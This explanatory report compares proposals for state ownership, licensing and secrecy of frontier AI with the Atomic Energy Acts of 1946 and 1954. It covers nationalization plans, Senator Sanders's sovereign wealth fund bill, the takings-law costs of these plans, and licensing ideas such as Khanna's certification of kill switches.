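# Proposals to Govern Frontier AI on the Model of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

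## What did the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 do, and what would copying it for AI mean?

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made atomic energy in the United States a federal monopoly under a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Since 2023 some commentators, legal scholars and politicians have proposed a similar law for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a handful of developers build. The proposals differ a good deal, partly because they draw on different laws. Congress rewrote the 1946 Act in 1954 to let private companies run reactors, and it abolished the AEC in 1974. People call all of these arrangements "the atomic model".

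Developers train a frontier model by running a learning algorithm over a very large body of data, using many thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. The result is a long list of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A developer can publish the weights for anyone to download, or keep them on its own servers and let customers send requests through an interface (an API). Anyone copying the 1946 Act for AI would have to decide which of these things to control, and the answer is less obvious than it was for plutonium.

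### The commission and its overseers

President Harry Truman signed the Act on August 1, 1946, less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) states at the outset that the effects of civilian atomic energy on society, politics and the economy could not yet be determined, and that any legislation would need revision. It still made defence and security "paramount" and ranked public welfare, free competition and world peace below them, to be pursued "so far as practicable".

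The President appointed five commissioners with the Senate's consent and could remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They served staggered five-year terms after an initial two-year period, and could hold no other job. A member of the armed forces headed the commission's Division of Military Application, and a liaison committee from the War and Navy Departments could contest any decision on military uses that it thought harmful to either department. If the Secretary of either department agreed, he could take the dispute to the President, whose decision was final. The commission could build bombs only with the President's express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year.

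Congress also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the commission. It had nine senators and nine representatives, and no party could hold more than five of either chamber's nine seats. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee also handled every bill that dealt mainly with atomic energy, and it had subpoena power and its own technical staff.

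### Who owned the plants and the material

Only the commission could own a plant that produced fissionable material, with one exception for research. The commission also owned all fissionable material, which included plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotope 235, and anything else that it determined could release substantial energy through a chain reaction. It could therefore expand what it owned by adding materials to the list. An owner who lost title was due just compensation, the payment that the Fifth Amendment requires when the government takes private property. If the owner thought the commission's figure was too low, the commission paid half of it and the owner could sue for more.

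The commission kept title to the material but could distribute it, free or for a charge, to researchers, doctors and licensed users, and Congress told it to distribute enough for "widespread independent research". No applicant could receive enough for a bomb. The commission had to recall material from anyone who ignored its safety standards or used the material in a way that the application had not disclosed. The research exception to the rule on plants set a similar limit. A private laboratory could own a plant if the commission judged that the plant could not make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. An AI law could similarly exempt training runs below a certain amount of computing power.

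The commission could hire companies, instead of using federal employees, to produce fissionable material in plants it owned. The companies had to report to the commission, accept frequent inspection, follow its security rules and get its permission before subcontracting. Applied to AI, this arrangement, known as government-owned, contractor-operated, would let the state take over a laboratory's assets while the people who built them kept working there.

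The government's monopoly was only partial. Private owners could mine uranium ore, and needed a licence only to transfer or export it after it had left the ground, with an exemption for unimportant quantities. The commission could requisition ore if necessary, and Congress reserved the uranium in public lands, but it banned private ownership outright only once the material became usable in a bomb. Congress treated patents similarly. It revoked, with compensation, those useful solely for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and allowed others, subject to licensing.

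There was little private property to take in 1946. The Army's Manhattan Engineer District had run the entire atomic programme before the new commission took over, according to *Nuclear Power*, an article in the Michigan Law Review. Congress directed the President to transfer the government's own plants, weapons, contracts and technical information to the commission. An American AI law would start from the opposite position, since private companies own the leading models.

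### Licences

Outside the commission's own work, nobody could use atomic energy or make equipment for using it without a licence. Research and development and medical therapy were exempt. Before licensing any other use, the commission had to conclude that it had become practical for industry or commerce, then send the President a report estimating its social, political, economic and international effects. The President forwarded the report to Congress, and the commission could not license the use until ninety days had passed with Congress in session, which gave legislators a chance to forbid it before anyone built a business on it.

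The licences gave their holders little security. The commission could revoke them at any time, under procedures it set itself. It could not grant exclusive rights, it had to refuse or restrict any licence that might foster a monopoly, and it could require licensees to share technical data so that others could enter the field.

The 1946 Act's most important restriction was that no licence could cover an activity that produced fissionable material, even as a by-product, apart from the narrow research exception. A reactor that runs on uranium makes plutonium as it operates, so a private company could not get a licence for an ordinary power reactor. Despite its formal licensing system, the Act therefore prohibited the most important civilian use of atomic energy by private companies.

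The act backed these rules with criminal penalties. A wilful breach of the bans on owning plants or possessing material carried up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. If the offender meant to injure the United States, a jury could recommend life imprisonment or death. The commission could also ask a court for an injunction against anyone who was "about to" break the law.

### Restricted data

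The Act's provisions on information had the least precedent in American law. Congress created a category called restricted data, which it defined as "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of fissionable material, and the use of that material to produce power. The only exception was data that the commission determined it could publish without harming defence and security.

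The definition of restricted data doesn't mention who produced the data or where. Lawyers later drew from this the doctrine that nuclear information is "born secret". As Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?*, other information becomes a government secret only when an official classifies it, whereas restricted data is secret from the moment it exists, even if an undergraduate works it out alone. Whether the Constitution allows Congress to do this to private speech remains unsettled, since the one court case to test it ended inconclusively.

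The punishment for disclosing restricted data depended on the offender's state of mind. Someone who intended to injure the United States could be sentenced to death or life imprisonment if the jury recommended it. The maximum was twenty years for someone who intended to help a foreign nation, and ten years for someone who only had reason to believe the data would serve either end. The commission's contractors and licensees had to agree in writing to keep restricted data from any individual until the Federal Bureau of Investigation had looked into that person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the commission had cleared him. Congress also barred the exchange of information on industrial uses with other nations until it declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards existed. In the same section, it instructed the commission to encourage the free interchange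 of ideas on which science depends, but left the commissioners to work out how to do so while enforcing these restrictions.

In 1954 Congress added "design" to the definition of restricted data, which already covered the manufacture and use of atomic weapons. Design included the research and development data behind a blueprint. Writers on AI tend to quote this later wording. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of ways to restrain dangerous AI, introduces restricted data through the 1946 Act and then gives the 1954 text as the Act's definition, though it later notes that "design" was added. The difference matters little for bombs but more for AI, because an AI secrecy law would mostly be aimed at research.

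### What Congress changed in 1954, 1964 and 1974

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* kept the commission but ended its monopoly on plants. Companies could now own reactors and plants that produced nuclear fuel, under a federal licence. The commission had to find in writing that a type of facility had practical value, but the Act dropped the ninety-day wait before Congress. A commercial licence could run for up to forty years, and no firm under foreign control could hold one. Builders needed a construction permit first and an operating licence once the plant was finished. Anyone with an interest at stake could demand a hearing. These are the features of a regulator, and they are what most people have in mind when they think of nuclear licensing today.

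Congress loosened some secrecy rules and tightened others. It told the commission to review restricted data continuously and declassify whatever it could release without "undue risk", whereas the 1946 Act had only let it exempt data from time to time. Congress also created a new offence for insiders. An employee, contractor or licensee who knowingly passed restricted data to an unauthorised person could be fined up to $2,500 without proof of intent to do harm.

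The United States kept ownership only of special nuclear material, the new name for fissionable material. It owned all of this material, and reactor companies had to lease their fuel from the government. If Congress declared war or a national emergency, the commission could take back the fuel and run a private plant, paying compensation for any damage. Private ownership of the fuel became legal only in 1964. Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called the change the most significant amendment to atomic energy law in ten years. The U.S. Congress' *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) left the commission's power to regulate the material unchanged, which shows that by then the government no longer treated ownership as necessary for regulation.

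The commission itself lasted another decade. It both promoted and regulated nuclear power, which critics widely regarded as a conflict of interest, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) summary of its own founding. A longer history on the NRC's website says that during the 1960s a growing number of critics charged that the earlier commission's rules on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment were too weak. By 1974 supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should promote and regulate it. Wellock and Boyle (2025), official historians at the commission's two successor bodies, record that President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11 of that year. The NRC took over licensing in January 1975. A separate research and development agency took over the commission's other work and became part of the new Department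 of Energy in 1977. The NRC regulates civilian nuclear activity and owns no reactors.

Appeals to atomic precedent can support quite different policies. In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025), in The National Interest, Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic recommend the 1954 law as a guide for AI because it opened nuclear technology to private business under one federal regulator. Congress had done nearly the opposite in 1946. Their account also somewhat oversimplifies the situation in 1954, when the regulator still owned every reactor's fuel and manufactured the country's nuclear weapons.

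### Three powers, and what they would attach to in AI

The 1946 Act gave the federal government three main powers, and one can judge any AI proposal by how many of them it copies.

**State ownership** means that the government holds title and private parties have, at most, possession or a contract to operate. For AI, the government would own model weights and the data centres where developers train and run models. Mark and Scher instead compare chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, like fuel rods, whereas weights are files, and legal title does little to stop someone who has stolen a copy from running it. A government that owned the weights would still have to guard them.

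A **licensing monopoly** makes an activity illegal without the commission's permission, which is a much stronger power than requiring people to register, report or publish test results. An AI version would apply to training and release. Mark and Scher describe something like this, which they call approval regulation, where a product may not be developed or released until a regulator has approved it. They apply it to training runs, the publication of weights and access through an API. Their precedents are the regulators of aircraft and drugs and the NRC, but not the AEC of 1946. This shows why it is hard to use licensing to test whether a proposal follows the 1946 Act, since licensing was part of the Act but also outlived it. A plan for licences alone has more in common with the NRC than with the original commission, which owned the material that its licensees used.

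**Classified status** means that a statute makes a whole field of information secret, whoever produces it. In AI, it would apply to research findings, such as a new training method or a more efficient algorithm. Mark and Scher hold that no agency has standing authority to classify such research, so Congress would have to grant it. Congress could let officials classify particular findings, which would extend the ordinary system of government secrets to private laboratories. To copy the 1946 Act, it would instead have to define a category of findings that are secret as soon as a researcher reaches them.

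By this measure, the 1946 Act gave the government all three powers in full. The 1954 Act kept licensing and secrecy but limited state ownership largely to the fuel and the government's own plants, and in 1964 Congress ended the government's exclusive ownership of the fuel. The NRC, taken by itself, is a licensing body.

### What the 1946 model is not

The same discussions also mention several other institutions, including the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its task was to deliver a weapon by a deadline, and the wartime effort ended before Congress settled who should control the technology in peacetime. A call for "a Manhattan Project for AI" is a call for the government to build something. The 1946 Act continued federal production but also governed what everyone else in the country could own, do and publish.

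The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, carries out inspections to check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It does not own or license American reactors. The 1946 Act was domestic law, though it left room for international control by providing that any later treaty would override conflicting parts of the statute.

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 is closer to procurement. It lets the president direct private production for national defence, for instance by requiring a company to fill government orders first. The company keeps its property and needs no general permission to operate, and the law does not make its research secret.

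The atomic energy law still in force is a last source of confusion. The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (2024), as amended through July 2024, no longer contains the sections that established the AEC, but it keeps the rules on restricted data, which may already apply to some AI systems. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that gives a user instructions for building a nuclear weapon may be communicating restricted data, even if it pieced them together from public sources. If anyone could extract such information from a model's published weights, the weights themselves might count as born secret. This argument concerns nuclear secrets inside AI models, while the proposals for an atomic-style law would apply the same kind of control to AI whether or not it contains nuclear information.

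## Who wants the government to own the most advanced AI, and what would their plans do?

In an August 2023 Politico essay, *There's Only One Way To Control AI*, Charles Jennings called on the United States to "nationalize key parts of AI" and offered the Atomic Energy Commission as a model. Jennings had run an AI company partnered with the California Institute of Technology. His essay follows the 1946 Act more closely than any later ownership plan does, though he now asks for much less. Other writers want the government to lend AI companies its laboratories, to take the companies over if they fail, or to hold half their stock.

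### Jennings's Humane AI Commission

Jennings bases his argument on how little anyone understands these systems. In 2014 his laboratory was training a program called NeuralEye to match photographs of the same face. A colleague gave it a picture of his eight-year-old son, who was not among the 14,000 faces in its data, and NeuralEye ranked the father as the third-closest match. Jennings could see no resemblance, and the engineer who wrote the algorithm couldn't explain the match. Jennings had access to the code, the training data and the patents, but he still doesn't know how the program did it. He concludes that laws requiring technical transparency would achieve little, and he doubts that Congress could design safeguards for systems that surprise their own makers.

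The story is weak evidence of danger, since a program that compares faces might well pick up a family likeness, and nobody was harmed. But it helps explain why Jennings wants the government to own advanced models as well as regulate the industry. An owner can order the staff to switch off a model when it does something unexpected, while a regulator usually has to say in advance what companies may not do.

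He would apply federal control only to the world's most advanced models, which he calls the "nuclear reactors" of AI. A new Humane AI Commission, led by AI experts and kept as far from party politics as possible, would take control of these models from companies such as Microsoft and Google. For the rest of the industry he favours a few narrow rules: stronger export controls, reporting duties for developers, and watermarks on deepfakes.

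The state would own these models and private firms would operate them. Alexander Hartley took up Jennings's idea in the Boston Review essay *To Whom Does the World Belong?* (2024). Tanglao's *ML should belong to governments like nuclear fission and fusion* (2024) reproduces his explanation of the precedent. Hartley says the AEC controlled the core of the nuclear enterprise and left most of the work to contractors, while Westinghouse built and operated power plants. The power plants came under the 1954 Act, but the description fits the plants that made bomb material under the 1946 Act.

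Jennings reached this position by ruling out the alternatives. Earlier in 2023 hundreds of AI experts had signed an open letter calling for a temporary halt to major AI development, which he thought would mainly benefit China. He granted that the free market had given the United States its lead, but he wrote that leaving AI to large technology companies would be like Truman entrusting nuclear bombs to Westinghouse. He had little more faith in existing agencies, because laws change much more slowly than AI. He particularly criticised approval systems like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new drug may be sold. He wrote that large technology companies often favoured such systems, and that they would make it much harder for small companies to use AI.

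Some of this counts against his own plan. He expects the federal takeover to be "monumental" and painful, so it could make the industry lose ground to China, as a pause could. A new commission would also need money, and perhaps new powers, from Congress, whose bickering he complains about.

In Jennings's scenario, a president announces a national AI emergency plan within a hundred days of the January 2025 inauguration. The government then takes control of critical AI resources, as Franklin Roosevelt took over parts of General Motors and other manufacturers during the Second World War. Jennings calls this "the Truman option", but the AEC got all its powers from a statute that Congress debated for months before Truman signed it. Jennings says that Roosevelt's takeovers were temporary, whereas he wants his commission to guide AI for generations. A reply carried by OODA Loop, a technology and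 security site, treats the AEC's later record as a warning against nationalization.

Jennings also never says what would count as an AI "reactor." Congress in 1946 could name plutonium and enriched uranium, and a chemist could test for them, but "most advanced" is a ranking that changes whenever somebody releases a better model. If the commission took ownership of a company's best model but left the company its staff and chips, the company could train a better one that the government didn't own. To keep control of the frontier, the government would have to own each successor as well, which comes close to owning the laboratory. With a threshold in computing power, companies would at least know in advance which training runs the government meant to claim. Jennings doesn't say what the government would pay the owners either, though American law would require it to pay them something.

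In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Jennings responded by again calling for government oversight, but of a different kind than before. According to Ufberg's article *What AI nationalization could really look like*, in the business magazine Fast Company, Jennings now wants companies to keep building, owning and selling their models, with a panel of experts reviewing the most powerful ones before release. He compares the companies to drug makers, which own their products but have to convince reviewers that they are safe.

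That is the FDA model he rejected in 2023. His earlier worry about small companies applies less if the review covers only the most powerful models, which small companies seldom build. But he has dropped state ownership and kept something like licensing, so the best-known advocate of an AEC for AI now favors a system closer to the NRC.

Drawing on Jennings's comparison, Hartley asks whether private companies should be able to patent AI at all if it is as dangerous and lucrative as its developers claim. The 1946 Act, which revoked some atomic patents, is a partial precedent. But a ban on AI patents would shift little control, because a company that keeps its weights on its own servers can shut out competitors without a patent. To get the leverage that Hartley admires in the AEC, the government would have to own the models or the machines that run them, and a patent ban would not give it ownership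 of either.

### Contractor-run laboratories

The Department of Energy still uses the AEC's government-owned, contractor-operated arrangement, with companies, universities and consortia running most of its 17 national laboratories. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood (2024) gives the example of Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which the contractor UT-Battelle runs, and adds that computer makers such as IBM and HPE have worked under such contractors for decades.

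This could appeal to anyone who wanted to nationalize an AI company, because the researchers would stay on a private payroll, outside the civil-service pay scale. The government would still need officials who understood the work well enough to supervise it. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, counts more than 95,000 contractors at the Department of Energy under some 14,000 federal officials, who supervise them "at least theoretically". Daniel Poneman was the department's Deputy Secretary from 2009 to 2014, so his joke about its supervision carries some weight.

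Poneman wants to use these laboratories for AI but does not propose that the government take over any AI company. He thinks the analogy between AI and fission breaks down quickly, partly because private firms already hold the technology and the money. Under his plan, the companies would come to the laboratories for access to three of the world's fastest supercomputers, the scientists who built them, and the department's expertise in supplying electricity, which he thinks may be the tightest limit on AI.

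Poneman's example is the Idaho National Laboratory, which helps several competing companies develop new reactor designs. The laboratory signs a confidentiality agreement with each company and keeps the teams of scientists apart so that no company learns another's secrets. Poneman thinks AI developers could share a government laboratory in the same way. He would also apply the Department of Energy's practices for guarding nuclear secrets, which date back to the 1946 Act, to sensitive AI work, but he does not ask Congress to make AI findings secret by law.

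Poneman would copy the AEC's use of contractors but not its monopoly. His model for legislation is the 1954 Act, which he credits with giving industry clear rules. He wants Congress to write a similarly comprehensive law on the deployment, use and export of AI, but does not say whether companies would need a licence under it.

Poneman notes that the department has traditionally built its supercomputers in six-year cycles, while Nvidia and AMD, the leading designers of AI chips, had announced plans to release new ones every year. He takes this as a reason for the laboratories to learn from private companies. The department's slower cycle also suggests a difficulty for anyone who would go further and move frontier development into these laboratories, and a government that owned the whole industry would have fewer companies to learn from.

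### Nationalizing after a crash

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders want the government to take over OpenAI and Anthropic, but only if investors decide that the companies have no financial value. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, an essay published in The Guardian in August, Schneier and Sanders (2026) doubt that either company will ever make a lasting profit. Training a frontier model is expensive, and a newer model replaces it within months. The best models perform much alike, which holds prices down, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only a few months behind.

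They would split each company in two. The part that develops models and products would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. The data centres would become a utility, like a public water or electricity company, with local or regional owners and strict rules on prices. They note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories.

Schneier and Sanders's plan goes further than Jennings's on ownership, because the government would run the laboratories as well as own them. Pay would follow civil-service levels, and researchers who wanted more could go elsewhere, as many probably would. If models become outdated within months, a government that kept the current weights but lost the people who can build the next model would have little of value. Schneier and Sanders mention the national laboratories as a model, but the AEC could let its contractors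 set salaries, and their plan gives up that arrangement, the one that would help it most.

They copy nothing else from the 1946 Act. They would let private laboratories survive alongside the public ones, so there is no licensing monopoly, and they want the public models to be open and transparent, the opposite of the Act's rules on restricted data. Their plan might produce a good public AI service, but it would do little to contain a dangerous technology because every other developer would carry on, including those whose free models had helped to ruin OpenAI and Anthropic.

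The collapse that Schneier and Sanders are waiting for has not happened. Both companies filed in June 2026 to go public, amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations, and even Schneier and Sanders call the growth in use of the companies' products "staggering".

Dustin Guastella thinks the public should own whatever it bails out. In *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, he writes that AI companies account for roughly a third of the stock market's value, so if the boom is a bubble, its collapse would bring down the world economy and force the government to act. Schneier and Sanders would let investors lose their money first, whereas Guastella has in mind a rescue that the government might not be able to refuse.

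But he does not want to wait for one. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), a reply to his essay, describes him as arguing for Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to put half the stock of the big AI laboratories into a public fund.

### Half the stock

Senator Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced his bill in June 2026. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that AI was built from other people's work and rests on the collective knowledge of humanity, so humanity should share the wealth. Jennings had made a similar point about seven decades of publicly funded research, but he worried mainly about losing control of AI, while Sanders worries mainly about who gets rich from it.

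According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, any company that takes in at least $200 million a year from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics would owe a one-time tax of 50 percent of its equity, payable in shares within 90 days. It would also have to separate its AI business from its other businesses within those 90 days. Companies that crossed the threshold later would owe the tax then. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reports that the government would also receive half of any shares a company issued afterwards, including shares given to employees as pay.

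A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would hold the shares and vote them. The President would nominate its members from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No party could hold more than four seats. The structure resembles the AEC's, but the commission would own only shares, and each company would still own its weights and data centres. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a proposal but would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass one.

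The senator's plan therefore copies part of state ownership but includes neither a licensing monopoly nor secrecy. Its $200 million threshold has little to do with danger. A company that rents out data centres and has never trained a model could owe half its stock, while a laboratory with a very powerful model but no customers would owe nothing. Jennings's threshold was vague, but it was based on what models can do.

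The fund is mostly a way to share money. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 percent annual dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 each for a population of about 340 million. Those cheques would use up the whole dividend, leaving no money for health care, education and housing until the companies grew.

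The source of the cash is less clear. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*, a report by the news agency AFP, describes both OpenAI and Anthropic as loss-making, and companies that lose money rarely pay dividends. The fund might have to sell shares to cover its payments, and every sale would reduce the public's share of the votes.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund, tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) in June called Sanders's bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Some other bills would only order a study of nationalization.

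### What the Constitution would make the government pay

The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation, which courts usually set at fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the date of the taking. They do not consider what the owner spent on the property or how useful it will be to the government. Taking an AI company would therefore be expensive for the government, because the company's share price includes the profits investors expect for many years.

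Buying Anthropic alone could cost the government about $965 billion, the recent valuation the Associated Press reported in June in *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). A court might settle on a different figure, since valuations of private companies usually rest on what a few investors paid for a small part of the stock, but it would start from something like this one. The $965 billion is nearly five times the federal research and development portfolio, which Schneier and Sanders put at $200 billion. If the Treasury borrowed the money at 4 percent, it would pay about $39 billion a year in interest.

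The 1946 Act required the government to pay half the price at once to an owner who disputed it. Under that rule, the government would have to pay $482.5 billion before the lawsuit began, and it would then own one of several frontier developers.

The government would get a valuable company for its money. But the company would be worth less if the government restricted its models or gave them away, since the price would reflect the profit expected from selling them. Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, told Ufberg that he finds outright purchase implausible because the companies cost too much and the government would probably damage what it was trying to control.

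Taking only the most advanced models, as Jennings proposed in 2023, might not save the government much. A frontier developer earns most of its money from its best models, and a court would have to price weights that the company has never offered for sale. If the government hired the company to run the models, the company could keep some of its income, which might reduce the compensation it was owed. But if the government also claimed every future model, the owners could argue that the government had taken the whole business.

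Under Schneier and Sanders's plan, the government could pay less by waiting for Anthropic's value to fall. If its shares lost 90 percent of their value, the company would cost $96.5 billion. If it went bankrupt, the shareholders might get nothing, and the government could buy the assets from the creditors, who have first claim on them. Schneier and Sanders say they want no golden parachute for investors, and a bankruptcy would achieve that without a special law.

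Shareholders would have an incentive to argue that the company was only short of cash and that the government had exploited a panic. A similar dispute followed the 2008 rescue of the insurer AIG, when the government took almost 80 percent of the company's stock in exchange for an emergency loan. A large shareholder sued, and the trial judge found in 2015 that the government had no authority to demand the stock. He awarded no damages, because without the loan the shares would probably have become worthless. An appeals court later ruled that the shareholder had no right to bring the claim. The case suggests that a real collapse would protect the government from a large award, though perhaps not from years in court. The government would be in a weaker position if its own threats had caused the fall, because courts generally disregard a drop in value caused by the planned taking.

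Senator Sanders would have the government acquire the AI companies' shares without paying for them by calling the transfer a tax. The government owes no compensation for an ordinary tax, even a heavy one. Ilya Somin, a law professor, rejects that label in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026). He argues that the plan would violate the Takings Clause, the part of the Fifth Amendment that requires compensation. A court might agree, because the plan demands specific property, voting shares, so that the government can use the votes, whereas an ordinary tax demands money and lets the taxpayer decide how to raise it. If Somin is right, the government would have to pay for the shares or give up taking them. Sanders estimates that they are worth $7 trillion, roughly what the federal government spends in a year.

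Even if a court accepted that the levy was a tax, it might classify it as a "direct tax." Brooks and Gamage's *The Indirect Tax Canon, Apportionment, and Drafting a Constitutional Wealth Tax* explains that the Constitution requires Congress to apportion direct taxes among the states by population. This would be absurd for a tax on AI stock, because a state with 1 percent of the population would have to supply 1 percent of the revenue, or about $70 billion in shares, even if it had no AI companies. Glogower (2024) points out that a court could block a federal wealth tax just by labelling it direct.

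The bill's summary calls the levy an excise, which traditionally means a tax on an activity or a transaction and needs no apportionment. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* also describes it as a tax on activity. Opponents would answer that what a company owes depends on its equity and hardly at all on its activity, since two companies with the same AI sales could owe very different amounts. Brooks and Gamage think it is uncertain how the Supreme Court would rule on wealth taxes, and a tax that must be paid in voting shares is more unusual than the cases tax lawyers usually discuss.

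The bill's supporters also have a moral reply to the complaint that it would rob investors. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that executives who predict that their products will devastate people's livelihoods can hardly call partial nationalization unfair. That argument may persuade voters, but it would not help much in court. Fair market value depends on what a buyer would pay for the shares, and the prospect of a company putting people out of work does not lower that price and may even raise it.

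### Who would control the owner?

Even if a government could afford to buy the companies, it would still have to decide who ran them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, fears what nationalization would mean under leaders such as Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping. Hartley, in the passage Tanglao reproduces, concedes that giving the executive branch power over atomic weapons has been extremely dangerous, but asks whether anyone would feel safer if private arms companies had owned the bombs and the blueprints.

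Few people would, but AI differs from the bomb in a way that weakens the reply. A president cannot do much to his own citizens with a nuclear weapon, but he could do a lot to them with a system that reads their messages and predicts what they will do. Private owners might abuse such a system too, but they cannot arrest anyone, and the government could restrain them. If the government owned the system, the restraint would have to come from within the government.

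In 1946 Congress tried to provide that restraint by giving the commissioners fixed terms and creating a powerful joint committee to watch them. Jennings hoped for something similar. He wrote in Politico that AI policy had not yet become "hyper-politicized" and that a commission of experts could serve both parties' aims. By 2026 his optimism looked dated. According to AFP, the Trump administration had already taken stakes in mineral, semiconductor and quantum computing companies, and the president was considering buying shares in AI firms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into savings accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund.

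Critics on the right see the company stakes taken under Trump and the Sanders bill as the same mistake. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that too many people treated state shareholdings under Trump as dealmaking, and that the other party can now use such shareholdings to gain direct control of company boards. Somin likewise compares the bill's effects to those of Trump's policies. This argument should trouble supporters of either politician, because their opponents will eventually control the shares.

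Senator Sanders's bill contains some protection. Congress would draw up the list of nominees, and the party limit would stop a president from filling every seat with allies. But one party could still hold four of the seven votes, which is a majority. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which the senator cites with approval, avoids much of the problem by keeping its stakes small. AFP notes that it caps its holdings at 10 percent of any public company. The same cap on the American fund would give politicians far less to fight over, but it would also remove the power to block decisions, which the senator wants as much as the dividends.

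The bill would also give the commissioners conflicting duties. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone $1,000 a month* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that they would have to vote for these goals even against the company's financial interests, and argues that such votes would ruin the fund. A supporter could answer that public ownership would be pointless if the commissioners always voted for profit.

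The opposite danger may be more serious. Once every American receives a cheque that depends on the price of AI stock, voters and politicians have a reason to oppose any safety rule that might lower that price. If the managers of a fund that depends on AI profits also regulate AI companies, they could have the same conflict of interest as the AEC, which promoted the industry it regulated.

*The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, from the free-market think tank R Street, warns that the public could also lose control if companies gain influence over the officials who are supposed to restrain them. Its main example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once set American airline routes and fares. In the late 1970s, President Jimmy Carter asked the economist Alfred Kahn to deal with the problem, and Kahn concluded that the board served the airlines so thoroughly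 that the government should abolish it. The board regulated airlines but owned none, so the example counts at least as much against the review panel that Jennings now supports as against public ownership.

Some socialists are also unconvinced. The Jacobin reply to Guastella argues that employers value AI for replacing skilled work with cheaper, less skilled work, and that a new owner would not change that purpose. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) supports public ownership but doubts that it would take control away from elites. It suggests that workers whose jobs are under threat may have the largest stake in the technology's future. One of the seven members of Senator Sanders's commission would represent labour.

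## What would licensing by an atomic-style commission require?

A licence under the 1946 Act let its holder use something the government owned, while a licence under the 1954 Act let a company run a plant of its own. Under a 1946-style licence for AI, a developer would ask the commission for the use of a government model, much as a laboratory once asked for a small amount of plutonium. Under a 1954-style licence, the developer would train its own model, but would need permission first to train it and later to release it.

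Almost every plan to license AI follows the 1954 pattern, in which companies stay in private hands but need government permission. One is Senator Sanders's second bill, with Representative Greg Casar, which would require companies to get government authorization to develop an advanced model and approval to deploy it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Another is Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework, under which some companies would need a federal charter modeled on those of national banks, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains.

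Whether a commission owns what it licenses matters most when it revokes a licence. The AEC could recall its own material, and for ten years after 1954 it owned the fuel in every private reactor. If a commission revoked an AI licence, the weights would remain on the company's servers, and staff could keep running the model. To enforce the revocation, the commission would need either inspectors inside the company or control over something the company could not do without.

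### A nuclear commission for AI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI early in the debate, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Meet the Bulletin's new editor-in-chief, Sharon Weinberger* (2024). Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic made the historical case in The National Interest in November 2025. They begin with President Dwight Eisenhower's December 1953 speech to the United Nations, in which he warned that the Soviet Union had ended the American monopoly on atomic power. Congress rewrote the atomic energy law the next year, and they credit the new law with keeping the United States ahead in civilian and military nuclear technology for generations. They think a country facing a rival of that size needs the same approach to AI.

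Carrying this over to AI is a problem because AI companies already train and sell models without needing permission, whereas the licences of 1954 opened a field that had been closed to private companies. Requiring a licence would take away that freedom, and would have to be justified by making AI safer or by replacing a messier set of rules.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat whose district lies in Silicon Valley, wants licences mainly to restrain AI development. In June 2026 he called for an independent agency like the nuclear commission. In a note on September 10, he asked for an agency "like we have for nuclear power and airplanes" (Khanna, 2026). It would certify that a model had a kill switch and could not rewrite itself without human permission. Releasing an uncertified model would be a crime.

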